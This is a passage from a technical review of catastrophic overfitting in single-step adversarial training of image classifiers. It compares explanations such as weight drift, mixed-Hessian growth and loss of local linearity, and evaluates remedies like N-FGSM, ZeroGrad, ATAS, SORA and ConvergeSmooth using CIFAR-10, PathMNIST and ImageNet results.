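Most of these explanations concern different parts of the process, so they conflict only if each is presented as the only cause. For example, easy features could raise the curvature until FGSM fails. The network could then learn to infer labels from the harmless perturbations, using large weights in its early layers, while features shared between classes weaken.

| Proposed cause | Result that would count against it |
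|---|---|
| Easy features that need harder ones for robustness | Collapse at the same radius in data without such features |
| Self-fitting | Collapse just as readily when perturbations carry no label information |
| Large weights in early layers | Collapse without any unusual growth in those weights |
| Loss of shared features | Shared features that decline only after robustness has gone |
| Class-wide triggers | No change in predictions when one class's average perturbation is added to images of other classes |

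The easiest way to test whether self-fitting causes catastrophic overfitting would be to measure random-label accuracy, curvature and PGD-10 accuracy every ten batches. He et al. measured random-label accuracy only once per epoch, which is too coarse for an event that takes a few hundred batches. Random-label accuracy should rise before robustness falls if self-fitting is the cause, whereas a rise only afterwards would mean that self-fitting is a consequence.

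A more direct test would train with FGSM steps computed from labels drawn at random, independently of the image. These perturbations would contain no information about the correct class, so self-fitting could not lower the training loss. Collapse could still occur if curvature alone can disable the attack. One hint that it might is that the ImageNet network Kurakin and colleagues trained on least-likely-class steps showed no label leaking but still failed against multi-step attacks. However, that network may never have been robust, and the least likely class is not independent of the correct one.

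Zhao and colleagues propose extracting the triggers from a collapsed network and using them to induce collapse, but they have not yet tried this. Success alone would not favour their account over that of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who have already induced collapse with random patterns assigned to each class. The experiment would need to compare extracted triggers with random patterns of equal strength, at a radius such as 4/255 where training on ordinary CIFAR-10 does not collapse. For the result to be evidence that the extracted triggers are special, they would have to cause collapse at strengths where random patterns do not.

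## Weight drift and unstable training dynamics

Training changes only a network's weights, so any distortion of its loss surface must come from changes in those weights. Pan tracked the weights through a collapse and concluded that they drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not bring them back.

### A collapse at batch resolution

Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights θ. The other was their running average θ̄, which the training code updates after every batch:

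θ̄ ← 0.9995 θ̄ + 0.0005 θ

The collapse fell between two neighbouring checkpoints.

| | Current weights, last healthy checkpoint | Current weights, 100 batches later | Averaged weights, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Measured at checkpoints every 25 batches, the drop in robustness took 75 batches. The cosine started to fall a few hundred batches earlier. In the last 3,000 batches, its variance rose by a factor of 150 to 280 and its successive values became more strongly correlated, as often happens in systems close to a tipping point. Some of the extra variance may reflect the decline itself.

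Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% permanently lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These were mostly images that the healthy network had classified by a narrow margin. In a second training run, images lost their robustness in a similar order.

Clean accuracy does not always rise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, saw clean accuracy on the training images fall sharply when an FGSM-RS run collapsed. Their experiment and Pan's used different training attacks, and Pan also recomputed the statistics stored in the network's normalisation layers before every test. Either difference could have affected the results.

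### The path between the average and the current weights

To see what the training loss does along the way, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

θ(α) = θ̄ + α(θ − θ̄)

Pan interpolated between the averaged weights (α = 0) and the current weights (α = 1) for six pairs of checkpoints from before the collapse and six from after it, computing a fresh training attack at every point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every path and was no lower at the collapsed end. On the six later paths, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms, with the steep decline starting at α between 0.6 and 0.8.

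So no ridge of high loss separates the robust network from the collapsed one. Pan calls a direction v "blind" if, for training loss L and PGD-10 accuracy R,

|L(θ + αv) − L(θ)| ≤ pα and |R(θ + αv) − R(θ)| ≥ qα, with q much larger than p

Relative to their own levels, robustness changed about ten times as much as the loss did.

That ratio probably overstates how flat the loss is. Pan's set-up uses label smoothing of 0.4, which lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 64% and gives each of the other nine classes 4%. Cross-entropy against these targets cannot go below about 1.44, while a network that rates all ten classes equally likely has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change from a level of 1.9 is about 0.14, or a sixth of the range between uninformative and perfect predictions. The loss is still much flatter than the robustness, but it does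 change somewhat.

Pan's sketch of how blind directions arise also fits poorly with label smoothing. In it, the last layer's weights change so that the correct class's logit leads the others by more and more. Predictions stay the same, and the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the lead grows. With smoothing of 0.4, however, the loss is lowest at a lead of about 2.8 and rises beyond that, so training would reduce any larger lead.

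### Why training does not correct the drift

The expected change in the weights along v in one update is the learning rate times the downhill slope of the loss in that direction. If the slope is close to zero, the expected update does little to correct drift, and random variation between batches can move the weights far along v. Pan states this as an informal proposition.

This explanation accounts for the missing correction better than for the drift. Random noise should move the weights away from the collapse as often as towards it, and the timing of the collapse should vary a lot between runs. Yet all three of Pan's plain FGSM runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. That regularity looks more like the result of a steady push, and Pan describes the drift in plain FGSM training as persistently biased. A slope too small to see in a plot could provide that push over thousands of updates.

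The flat path does not rule out such a slope, partly because of how Pan measured the loss. A weight update holds the perturbation fixed, but Pan computed a new attack at each α. As the weights move, entries of the FGSM perturbation flip from +ε to −ε, and on a curved loss surface each flip can make the loss jump. Updates could therefore push the weights consistently in one direction while the jumps cancel the resulting fall in the loss.

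Pan also argues that if the drift has no persistent bias, the squared displacement of the weights grows in proportion to the number of updates T, while that of their average shrinks as 1/T. The two rates hold under different assumptions. If each update adds an independent random step with variance σ², the displacement after T updates has variance σ²T, and the average of all the positions so far has variance of about σ²T/3, which also grows. The 1/T rate holds if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, but then their displacement does not keep growing.

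A simpler reason for the average's resistance is that it lags behind the current weights. The latest n updates make up 1 − 0.9995ⁿ of the average, or 5% for 100 updates and 26% for 600. Pan's checkpoints end about 600 batches after the collapse, when roughly three quarters of the average still came from weights from before the collapse.

The current weights collapsed in 11 one-step runs on CIFAR-10. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and did not collapse within the 100 epochs in the other seven. Lag in the average cannot explain those seven runs if the current weights stayed collapsed for long, because the average would by then consist almost entirely of collapsed weights. On CIFAR-100, however, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing.

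### Resetting the weights to their average

If the average is still robust when the current weights fail, copying it back should rescue the run. Pan's rule works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights on 1,000 validation images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below the best value so far, replace θ with θ̄ and carry on training.
3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and stop after five.

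The benchmark that Pan follows already includes this measurement for choosing a checkpoint, so the rule adds no computation. The threshold is based on past runs, in which the deficit never exceeded 6.5 points over 600 healthy epochs and was at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse.

The rule requires a training method whose average stays robust. Pan built one whose loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus two penalties on the difference between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. Pan adapted the penalties from the one-step methods NuAT and FGSM-PGI. Without resets, this base method collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10.

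| Pan's runs on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| Base method, no resets | 50.67% on average for two seeds; 7.57% and 7.48% for the others |
| Base method, reset at 8 points | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| Reset at 10 points, one seed | 7.94% |
| Reset at epoch 18 whatever the accuracy, one seed | 49.99% |
| Extra regularisation instead of a reset, one seed | 7.05% |
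| Continuous weak pull towards the average | 50.45%, 50.29%, 50.39%, 7.14%, 50.11% |
| Continuous strong pull, one seed | 8.15% |
| Plain FGSM, with resets | 38.34% |
| Plain FGSM, continuous pull | 0.00% |

The four runs with an 8-point threshold averaged 50.45%, about the same as multi-step training with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

The best evidence for the reset is a pair of runs that were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of 8 points, the rule triggered a reset in the first abnormal epoch, and the run ended at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, it triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. The fixed reset at epoch 18 also worked for this seed, which shows that the recovery comes from the reset itself and that the detector only determines when it happens.

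The four-seed result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule acted in only one run. Another seed collapsed without the rule and survived with it, even though the rule triggered no reset. Pan notes that small code changes alter the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse, so luck probably contributed. Zero collapses in four runs is also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method reached 27.15% and 20.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the rule never acted there, so those results reflect the base method and the penalty strengths that Pan tuned for each dataset.

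No control experiment resets the network to an ordinary checkpoint from a few epochs earlier. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from returning to earlier weights, not from averaging.

On plain FGSM, the reset only matched the result the benchmark already gets by keeping the averaged weights. Without its limits, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself getting worse. Pan attributes this to the persistent bias in the drift, which shifts the average too. The remedy therefore fails on the method whose drift Pan measured in detail, and the main evidence for assuming unbiased drift is that the base method's average stayed robust. The rule also cannot respond to a collapse that does not show up in validation accuracy, and one run of the base method had such a collapse.

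### Growing gradients and a restricted set of weights

Five years earlier, Li, Wu and colleagues had found that training was less stable than Pan's flat path suggests. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights separately for each image in a fixed batch of 256 training images. Before the collapse, the average length of these gradients was steady, and the gradients largely cancelled each other when averaged over the batch. At epoch 64, when PGD-20 accuracy fell to zero, their average length rose sharply.

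They repeated that epoch with the learning rate cut from 0.1 to 0.01. The gradients grew more slowly and the collapse still happened, but later. The delay fits poorly with the suspicion that small learning rates make collapse more likely, though a smaller rate also moves the weights less over the same number of batches.

Their remedy confines training to directions in which the weights moved while the network was healthy:

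1. Train with single steps for a while and save the weights twice per epoch, stopping before any collapse.
2. Find the 80 perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation among the saved weights.
3. Return to the initial weights and train again, keeping only the part of each update that lies in those 80 directions.

With most movements of the weights forbidden, gradients stayed small and the network did not collapse. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was close to 50%, and with larger training perturbations it exceeded 51% under PGD-50. This is causal evidence of a sort, and it fits the idea that collapse happens when the weights move in a direction that healthy training does not use. However, the restriction leaves only 80 degrees of freedom out of some 11 million, and it also reduced robust overfitting in PGD training, so it may simply prevent overfitting in general.

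### Smoothing the training loss

At larger radii, collapse visibly disturbs the loss. *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with FGSM-RS, GradAlign and FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from a running average of the image's past perturbations. All three methods collapsed in all three runs. Each time, the loss on attacked images dropped sharply, the loss on clean images shifted slightly, and the smooth curve became irregular. Some runs later regained robustness, as both losses rose sharply and clean accuracy fell.

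They inferred from this that keeping the loss steady might prevent collapse. Their method, ConvergeSmooth, compares each batch's average clean loss with the average over the previous epoch. If the two differ by more than a threshold γ, it adds the size of the difference to the training loss. A similar term for attacked images is optional. The threshold follows the change in loss between the last two epochs, within fixed limits. Benchmarks list the resulting methods as FGSM-RS-CS and FGSM-MEP-CS.

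| Training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, from Zhao and colleagues (2023) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 50.1% | 14.8% | 67 |
| FGSM-RS with a pull towards past weights | 70.7% | 17.1% | 71 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 65.4% | 19.4% | 75 |
| FGSM-MEP | 53.3% | 19.0% | 92 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 63.8% | 23.7% | 101 |
| PGD | 65.3% | 26.3% | 370 |

These are averages over the best checkpoint of each of three runs, which is why the methods that collapsed do not score zero.

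The ablations give more direct evidence about the cause. On CIFAR-100, raising the upper limit on γ above 0.09 let the loss change more freely, and training collapsed again. At 12/255, stabilising the clean loss alone kept all three runs stable and gave better robustness than stabilising both losses. Halving the weight of the clean-loss term brought the collapse back. The importance of this term makes sense if the jump in clean accuracy that Pan recorded is part of the escape, but it is surprising if collapse barely affects clean behaviour. On Tiny-ImageNet, though, the term for attacked images was also necessary.

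The method may work by limiting changes in the clean loss generally, whereas Zhao and colleagues attribute its effect to correcting a few abnormal batches. With 128 images per batch, chance alone probably moves the average loss by more than the threshold of 0.03 most of the time. The penalty would then be active in most batches.

The pull towards past weights penalises the distance between the current weights and the average of earlier ones. It resembles Pan's continuous pull, which failed completely on plain FGSM, but this one stabilised FGSM-RS at twice the radius. The difference may be due to the random start, or to averaging over past epochs, which covers a longer history of weights. Training collapsed without the pull, and accuracy fell when the coefficient doubled from 0.1 to 0.2.

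*Rethinking Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports abrupt, irregular changes in the loss when networks collapse. Its remedy is Douglas-Rachford splitting, a classical method that minimises a sum of two functions by working on them alternately. The loss then converges more smoothly and robustness improves, especially on long schedules and at large radii, without the second backward pass that gradient penalties require. This result adds little to the evidence from ConvergeSmooth on whether these changes cause the collapse, because changing the optimiser affects much more than the smoothness of the loss.

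### The mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This is a second derivative of the loss, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input. As a table M, its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as input value j increases. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so the same entry is the rate at which the input gradient gⱼ changes as weight i increases. For small changes,

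weight gradient at x + δ ≈ u + Mδ

input gradient after a weight change Δθ ≈ g + MᵀΔθ

where u is the weight gradient at the clean image. A large M therefore means that a small perturbation can greatly alter the weight update, and that a small weight update can greatly alter the next attack.

Putting the two lines together shows how this could become unstable. Suppose one update with learning rate η trains on a single attacked image, so that Δθ = −η(u + Mδ). The rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for the same perturbation then changes from δ·g to

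δ·g − η u·(Mδ) − η|Mδ|²

The middle term can have either sign, but the last one always weakens the attack, and it grows with the square of M. With δ·g = 0.5, η = 0.1 and the middle term ignored, the predicted rise in loss falls to 0.4 when |Mδ| is 1 and to −0.4 when |Mδ| is 3. In the second case, the perturbation that used to raise the loss now lowers it. This does not amount to a collapse, because a fresh FGSM attack would use the new gradient, but the attack and the weights could start to oscillate in response to each other from one update to the next.

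The formula also connects two earlier findings. The gradients that Li, Wu and colleagues measured are u + Mδ for each image, so a surge in M would make them larger. *ZeroGrad* had linked large weight updates to tiny input gradients. FGSM moves every input value by the full ε however small its gradient is, so even values that hardly affect the loss contribute their whole column of M to the update. *ZeroGrad* suggests clipping the weight updates or setting the tiniest input gradients to zero.

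The 2026 paper's remedy is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty, one-step training consistently matched or exceeded the robustness of multi-step training, and the penalty also improved multi-step training. This is indirect evidence for the mechanism, since a penalty on a network's predictions could also prevent collapse by keeping the loss smooth in the input. Deliberately raising M in a run that would otherwise stay robust would be a stronger test.

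### One event seen from two sides

The weight-based and input-based accounts mostly describe the same event. The input gradient depends on the weights, and the mixed Hessian is the rate at which the gradient changes with them. Pan's warning signal, the cosine between two attacks, itself measures how the loss behaves around the input.

Two findings about where the damage lies are largely compatible. Lin and colleagues found the earliest and greatest distortion in the early layers, while Pan found that eight large convolutions near the end of the network accounted for 58% of the squared weight change. Those eight convolutions hold roughly 90% of a ResNet-18's weights, so the average weight elsewhere changed more. Restoring the 20% of layers that had changed most recovered little of the lost robustness, which suggests that the damage is widespread.

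The accounts differ on what makes the weights move. Unbiased drift does not easily explain the experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, in which adding a pattern to the images caused collapse at radii where training had been stable. Something in the data must open the path to collapse or push the weights along it. The recoveries at 16/255 are also hard to reconcile with drift in a direction where training exerts no force, because both losses rose steeply as robustness returned.

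To test whether noise or the training gradient drives the collapse, one could make several copies of a network a few hundred batches before it collapses, then continue training each copy with the images in a different order. If noise alone were responsible, the copies should drift in different directions and collapse at widely different times, if at all. If they all moved the same way, the gradient would be driving the collapse, and measuring curvature and the mixed Hessian along their shared path would show which grows first.

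## Changing the noise, the clipping and the step size

Of the protections against collapse, a random start adds the least computation, but researchers disagree about why it works. If the noise helps by adding variety, more noise should help more, but if it only shortens the perturbation, a smaller step would work as well without noise.

### Variety or length

Wong and colleagues favoured variety as the explanation, because FGSM-RS trains on points throughout the allowed region, not only at its corners. A test by Andriushchenko and Flammarion counts against this. When they moved every perturbation to a corner in PGD-10 training at 8/255, the model was as robust under PGD-50-10 (50.64%) as without that change (50.48%). The test is less decisive for one-step training, because a weak attack might benefit from variety that PGD does not need.

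Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own explanation was length, since the linear approximation behind the attack is more accurate for shorter perturbations. For an image with d values, averaging over the random starts of FGSM-RS gives

average squared length of δ = d · ( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

for any α from 0 to 2ε. For plain FGSM, the squared length is dε². With the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommended, the bracket equals 0.79ε², so the typical change per value is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 at a radius of 8/255. With a step of 2ε, the perturbation is as long as plain FGSM's, and Wong and colleagues' run with that step collapsed.

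If noise does nothing else, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should match FGSM-RS. Over five seeds, plain FGSM with this step averaged 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

However, all these runs used early stopping, and 7/255 is above the limit of 6/255 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found for plain FGSM. The test therefore shows that the two methods reach similar robustness, but not that they protect equally well against collapse. The limits suggest that FGSM-RS protects better. At a radius of 9/255, its perturbations have a typical size of 0.89 × 9/255, or about 8/255, which matches plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255. FGSM-RS still worked at 9/255, while plain FGSM collapsed at 8/255.

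### More noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues made the perturbations longer. They treat noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image that comes before the attack. On this view, the noise need not stay within the radius, and the attack should be centred on the noisy image. N-FGSM works as follows:

1. Add noise to every value of the image, drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε.
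2. Compute the gradient g at the noisy image.
3. Add ε · sign(g) and train on the result, without clipping it to the region around the clean image.

If ε is 8/255 and a value with a positive gradient receives noise of +14/255, N-FGSM's attack step brings the total perturbation to +22/255. Clipping would reduce this to +8/255. Clipping the noise without the attack step would give the same result, so the step would contribute nothing. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping lowered robust accuracy, and that the drop grew with the amount of noise.

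With noise between −k and k, the average squared length of the perturbation is d(k²/3 + α²). N-FGSM's default settings give 7dε²/3, or a typical change of about 12/255 per value at a radius of 8/255. These perturbations are longer than plain FGSM's, yet N-FGSM trained successfully on CIFAR-10 at every radius up to 24/255, so length alone does not determine when training collapses.

The length of the attack step alone does not explain why one method collapses and the other does not, because the step changes each value by ε both with noise and in plain FGSM. The length explanation therefore can't be defended by arguing that only this step counts because the noise is already in place when the attack computes its gradient.

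The amount of noise needed depends on the step size. The table gives the robust accuracy of models trained without clipping, measured under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and averaged over three seeds.

| Noise limit | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4/255 | 44.1% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| ±8/255 | 44.4% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| ±16/255 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 49.8% |

At the usual step size of 8/255, noise of half the radius was enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 10/255 required more noise, and at 12/255 training collapsed even with noise of ±8/255. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave almost the same results, so the exact distribution seems unimportant.

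Increasing the noise also reduces clean accuracy only slightly. At a step of 8/255, quadrupling the noise limit from ±4/255 to ±16/255 reduced clean accuracy from 81.5% to 80.6%. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 at the highest noise level reduced it by a further four points. Noise cannot replace the attack, though, because networks trained on noisy images without an attack step had little robustness at larger radii.

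The default settings did not work everywhere. On SVHN at 12/255, a ResNet-18 needed noise of up to 3ε. A wide residual network needed noise of 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a shorter step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.1% robust accuracy, compared with 16.5% for FGSM-RS. That small gain relied on a step of only 4/255 and a learning-rate schedule that de Jorge and colleagues found by accident while debugging.

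### Dropping unreliable parts of the gradient

In the earlier three-value image with gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.02), leaving the third value unchanged would reduce the predicted rise in loss by only 5%, but the squared length of the perturbation by a third. Small gradient entries are also more likely to change sign close to the image, in which case the step moves those values in the wrong direction.

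*ZeroGrad* presents two methods that leave such values out of the attack step. The first, also called ZeroGrad, starts from random noise within the radius and sets the smallest entries of each image's gradient to zero. It then takes a step of 2ε and clips the result. Every value whose gradient entry was not set to zero ends at the edge of the region, and the others keep their starting noise.

The share of entries to drop, q, needs tuning. The paper uses 35% for CIFAR-10, 45% for CIFAR-100 and 70% for SVHN, where much of each photograph is background. Training collapses if q is too low. Too high a value removes useful entries from the attack, and on CIFAR-10, raising q from 30% to 50% reduced robust accuracy from 48.0% to 46.0%. Longer training also needs a higher q. One workaround is to start with a low value and, if the network collapses, return to the previous checkpoint and continue with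 a higher one.

MultiGrad, the second method, tests the gradient's reliability directly by computing it at three random points around the image and keeping only the entries whose sign is the same at all three. It then takes a step of ε from the clean image.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ZeroGrad reached 47.6% accuracy and MultiGrad 47.9% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 45.1% for FGSM-RS and 50.0% for PGD-10 training. Both methods fell further behind PGD-10 training on SVHN, where MultiGrad reached 43.7%, ZeroGrad 39.4% and PGD-10 training 52.1%.

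These results also count against perturbation length as the main explanation. ZeroGrad changed each value by 6.5/255 on average, which is between the averages for FGSM-RS with a step of 8/255 (6.0/255) and with a step of 10/255 (6.8/255). FGSM-RS did not match ZeroGrad's robustness with any step size.

ZeroGrad took 22.6 minutes to train, almost the same as FGSM-RS. MultiGrad took 43.9 minutes. PGD-2 training took 33.8 minutes and reached 48.4% robust accuracy. MultiGrad is therefore hard to justify unless its three gradients can run in parallel on separate hardware.

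The paper also argues that MultiGrad resembles PGD even on a collapsed network, but chance alone explains the figures after a collapse. MultiGrad and PGD moved 11.5% of image values in opposite directions before a collapse and 12.8% afterwards, while for FGSM and PGD the share rose from 17.6% to 48.5%. MultiGrad moves a value only when three gradient signs agree. Random signs would agree a quarter of the time, and the agreed sign would be the opposite of PGD's in half of those cases, which gives 12.5%. For FGSM, chance gives 50%. MultiGrad may help prevent a collapse, but this comparison does not show that its attack still works after one.

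De Jorge and colleagues compared these methods at larger radii, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and choosing the best q for each radius. They measured accuracy under PGD-50-10 and averaged it over three seeds.

| Training method | Passes per update | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| ZeroGrad | 2 | 47.1% | 27.4% | 13.1% |
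| MultiGrad | 4 | 47.3% | 33.9% | 16.4% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

At a radius of 16/255, ZeroGrad avoided collapse but was less than half as robust as N-FGSM. MultiGrad's robustness had a standard deviation of 11.6 points across seeds, which suggests that at least one seed collapsed. PGD-2 training also became unstable at this radius, so a second attack step does not guarantee stable training.

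N-FGSM's robust accuracy was 3.2 points below that of PGD-10 training at 8/255 and 4.6 points below at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM's accuracy falls to 44.4% and 19.0%, respectively. Including the weight update, PGD-10 takes 11 passes for every 2 that N-FGSM takes, or 5.5 times as many. De Jorge and colleagues give a ratio of ten because they count only the attack.

### A separate step size for each image

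Another way to avoid misleading gradients is to take shorter steps on the images most likely to produce them. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* had found that training collapsed first on images with large input gradients. Its method, ATAS, therefore sets the step for each image to

α = γ / (c + √v)

where v is a running average of the squared length of that image's gradient, and γ and c are constants. On CIFAR-10, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. An image with a gradient length of 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, and one with a length of 0.03 gets a step of 4/255.

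A short step from a random start would leave the perturbation mostly noise, so ATAS starts from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch. An earlier method, ATTA, does the same with a fixed step size. ATAS must therefore store a perturbation for every training image, so for ImageNet the researchers had to shrink the stored perturbations from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32.

Because only the step size differs between ATAS and ATTA, comparing them isolates its effect. These are accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

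| Training method | ResNet-18 | Hours | Wide residual network | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.0% | 0.22 | 0.0% | 1.67 |
| ATTA | 42.5% | 0.30 | 46.8% | 1.70 |
| ATAS | 45.4% | 0.30 | 48.7% | 1.63 |
| PGD-10 | 46.0% | 1.23 | 51.3% | 8.49 |

The adaptive step added two to three points without extra computation, and ATAS came within a point of PGD-10 training on the smaller network. The researchers also added adaptive steps to FGSM-RS on the wide network, keeping the random start. Training did not collapse, even though the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 step in ordinary FGSM-RS. This suggests that collapse depends more on which images receive the long steps than on the average step length.

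The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. It derives bounds showing that ATAS converges faster than ATTA, but assumes that the loss is concave in the image, which is not true of neural networks. The paper also describes the ATAS bound as always better, but with the paper's setting of 0.5 for the running average, its main term is better than ATTA's only if the root-mean-square gradient length is at least 1.19 times the mean.

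### Estimating the step from curvature

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, set the step size from an estimate of the loss surface's curvature. They started from the observation that a collapsed network's accuracy varies erratically with the attack's step length. After FGSM training at 8/255, one network correctly classified 38% of images under an FGSM attack at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to almost zero at all three radii. They call this erratic pattern epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training on perturbations with too little variety in size and direction. Kim and colleagues had seen a similar distortion and responded by testing several step lengths on each image.

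SORA instead calculates where the loss should peak. Let p be the vector of gradient signs. Along this direction, the second-order approximation is

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) + ½α² pᵀHp

If the curvature pᵀHp is negative, the loss rises, peaks and then falls. Computing the Hessian H would be expensive, but the gradient g′ at the attacked image reveals how much the slope has changed. With r as the new slope along p divided by the original one, the best step is

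α* = α / (1 − r)

In the two-pixel example with h = 1, the slope along the FGSM direction is 0.3 at the image and 0.1 after a trial step of 0.1. This gives r = 1/3 and α* = 0.15, which is exactly where the loss peaks. If r is 1 or more, the slope has not decreased, so SORA uses the largest permitted step.

The backward pass that updates the weights can also provide g′, so the estimate is almost free. However, it arrives too late for the current batch. SORA therefore keeps a running average of r and uses it to limit the steps in the next batch:

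1. Add random noise within the radius to each image and compute the gradient signs.
2. For each image value, draw a step size uniformly between 0 and the current limit, and move by that amount in the direction of the sign.
3. Train on the result without clipping it to the region around the clean image.
4. Update the average of r and set the next limit to 0.02/(1 − r), or 2ε if that is smaller.

At a radius of 8/255, the limit falls below 2ε only when the average r is less than about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this happened only in a few early batches, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect. At this radius, accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.6% for SORA and 48.7% for N-FGSM. At 16/255, SORA had lower robust accuracy than N-FGSM (27.1% compared with 29.2%) but higher clean accuracy (67.7% compared with 61.2%).

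The estimate matters much more on PathMNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. At 8/255, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.9%.

| SORA on PathMNIST at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| Without random step sizes | 85.7% | 45.4% |
| With the step size clamped | 86.8% | 34.1% |
| Without the curvature-based limit | 89.9% | 17.2% |

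Random step sizes contributed only 0.2 points, which counts somewhat against explanations that emphasise variety. The curvature-based limit also varies the perturbations over time, but its larger effect suggests that the main problem was steps that were too large.

N-FGSM's results on PathMNIST support this. Halving its step to 4/255 raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.8% to 37.1%, whereas increasing the noise limit to 3ε raised it only to 20.6%. The shorter step would be a poor default, because it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. ZeroGrad did not exceed 16.4% on PathMNIST at any tested value of q.

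Teymourian and colleagues stress that SORA uses the same settings on every dataset, but they chose two of those settings using PathMNIST, which gives SORA an advantage there. Across the 27 combinations they tried, accuracy under PGD-10 ranged from 19.9% to 46.9%. Results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet are better evidence of generality. SORA reached 18.6% accuracy there under AutoAttack, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM.

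Their results for ATAS conflict with those in the original paper. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, they measured 8.9% under PGD-10, while the original reports 21.1% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. They had doubled γ/c to 32/255 at this radius, which may have caused the failure. But at 8/255 they used the same γ/c as the original, and their PGD-10 result was still eight points lower, so the implementations probably differ in some other way.

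### Matching the step to the gradient

Preventing catastrophic overfitting seems to depend on whether the gradient remains reliable over the whole attack step. ATAS and SORA shorten steps that are likely to go too far, while ZeroGrad and MultiGrad leave out the values whose gradients are least reliable. Noise probably makes the gradient reliable over a longer distance. With plain FGSM, the network can make the attack harmless by bending the loss surface along one path from each image. Strong noise makes the attack start somewhere else each time, so the network would have to bend the surface along many paths at once.

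Two of De Jorge and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. The loss surface in their plots stayed nearly linear after N-FGSM training but not after FGSM or FGSM-RS training, and longer steps needed more noise. They also multiplied each FGSM-RS perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1, which prevented collapse at every radius they tested. This result does not distinguish between the rival explanations, because the random factors make the perturbations both shorter and more varied.

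The pattern supports loss of local linearity as the immediate cause of collapse, but it does not explain why the network's loss surface becomes nonlinear. Strong noise might work by hiding fine detail that the network would otherwise exploit, much as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' low-pass filter prevented collapse at 8/255. That cannot be the full explanation, because N-FGSM also works at 16/255, where filtering failed.

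No fixed amount of noise or step size prevents catastrophic overfitting in every case, because the distance over which a gradient stays reliable depends on the data, the network and the stage of training. A setting that works on CIFAR-10 can fail on tissue images. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method is no longer fast if it takes several attempts to find a setting that works. Six N-FGSM runs use more forward-backward passes than one PGD-10 run of the same length.

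## Penalties that keep the loss locally linear

Random noise and shorter steps fit the attack to the network. Another approach keeps the ordinary FGSM attack and trains the network to stay nearly linear around each image, so that one step remains accurate:

training loss = L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · (a measure of non-linearity around x)

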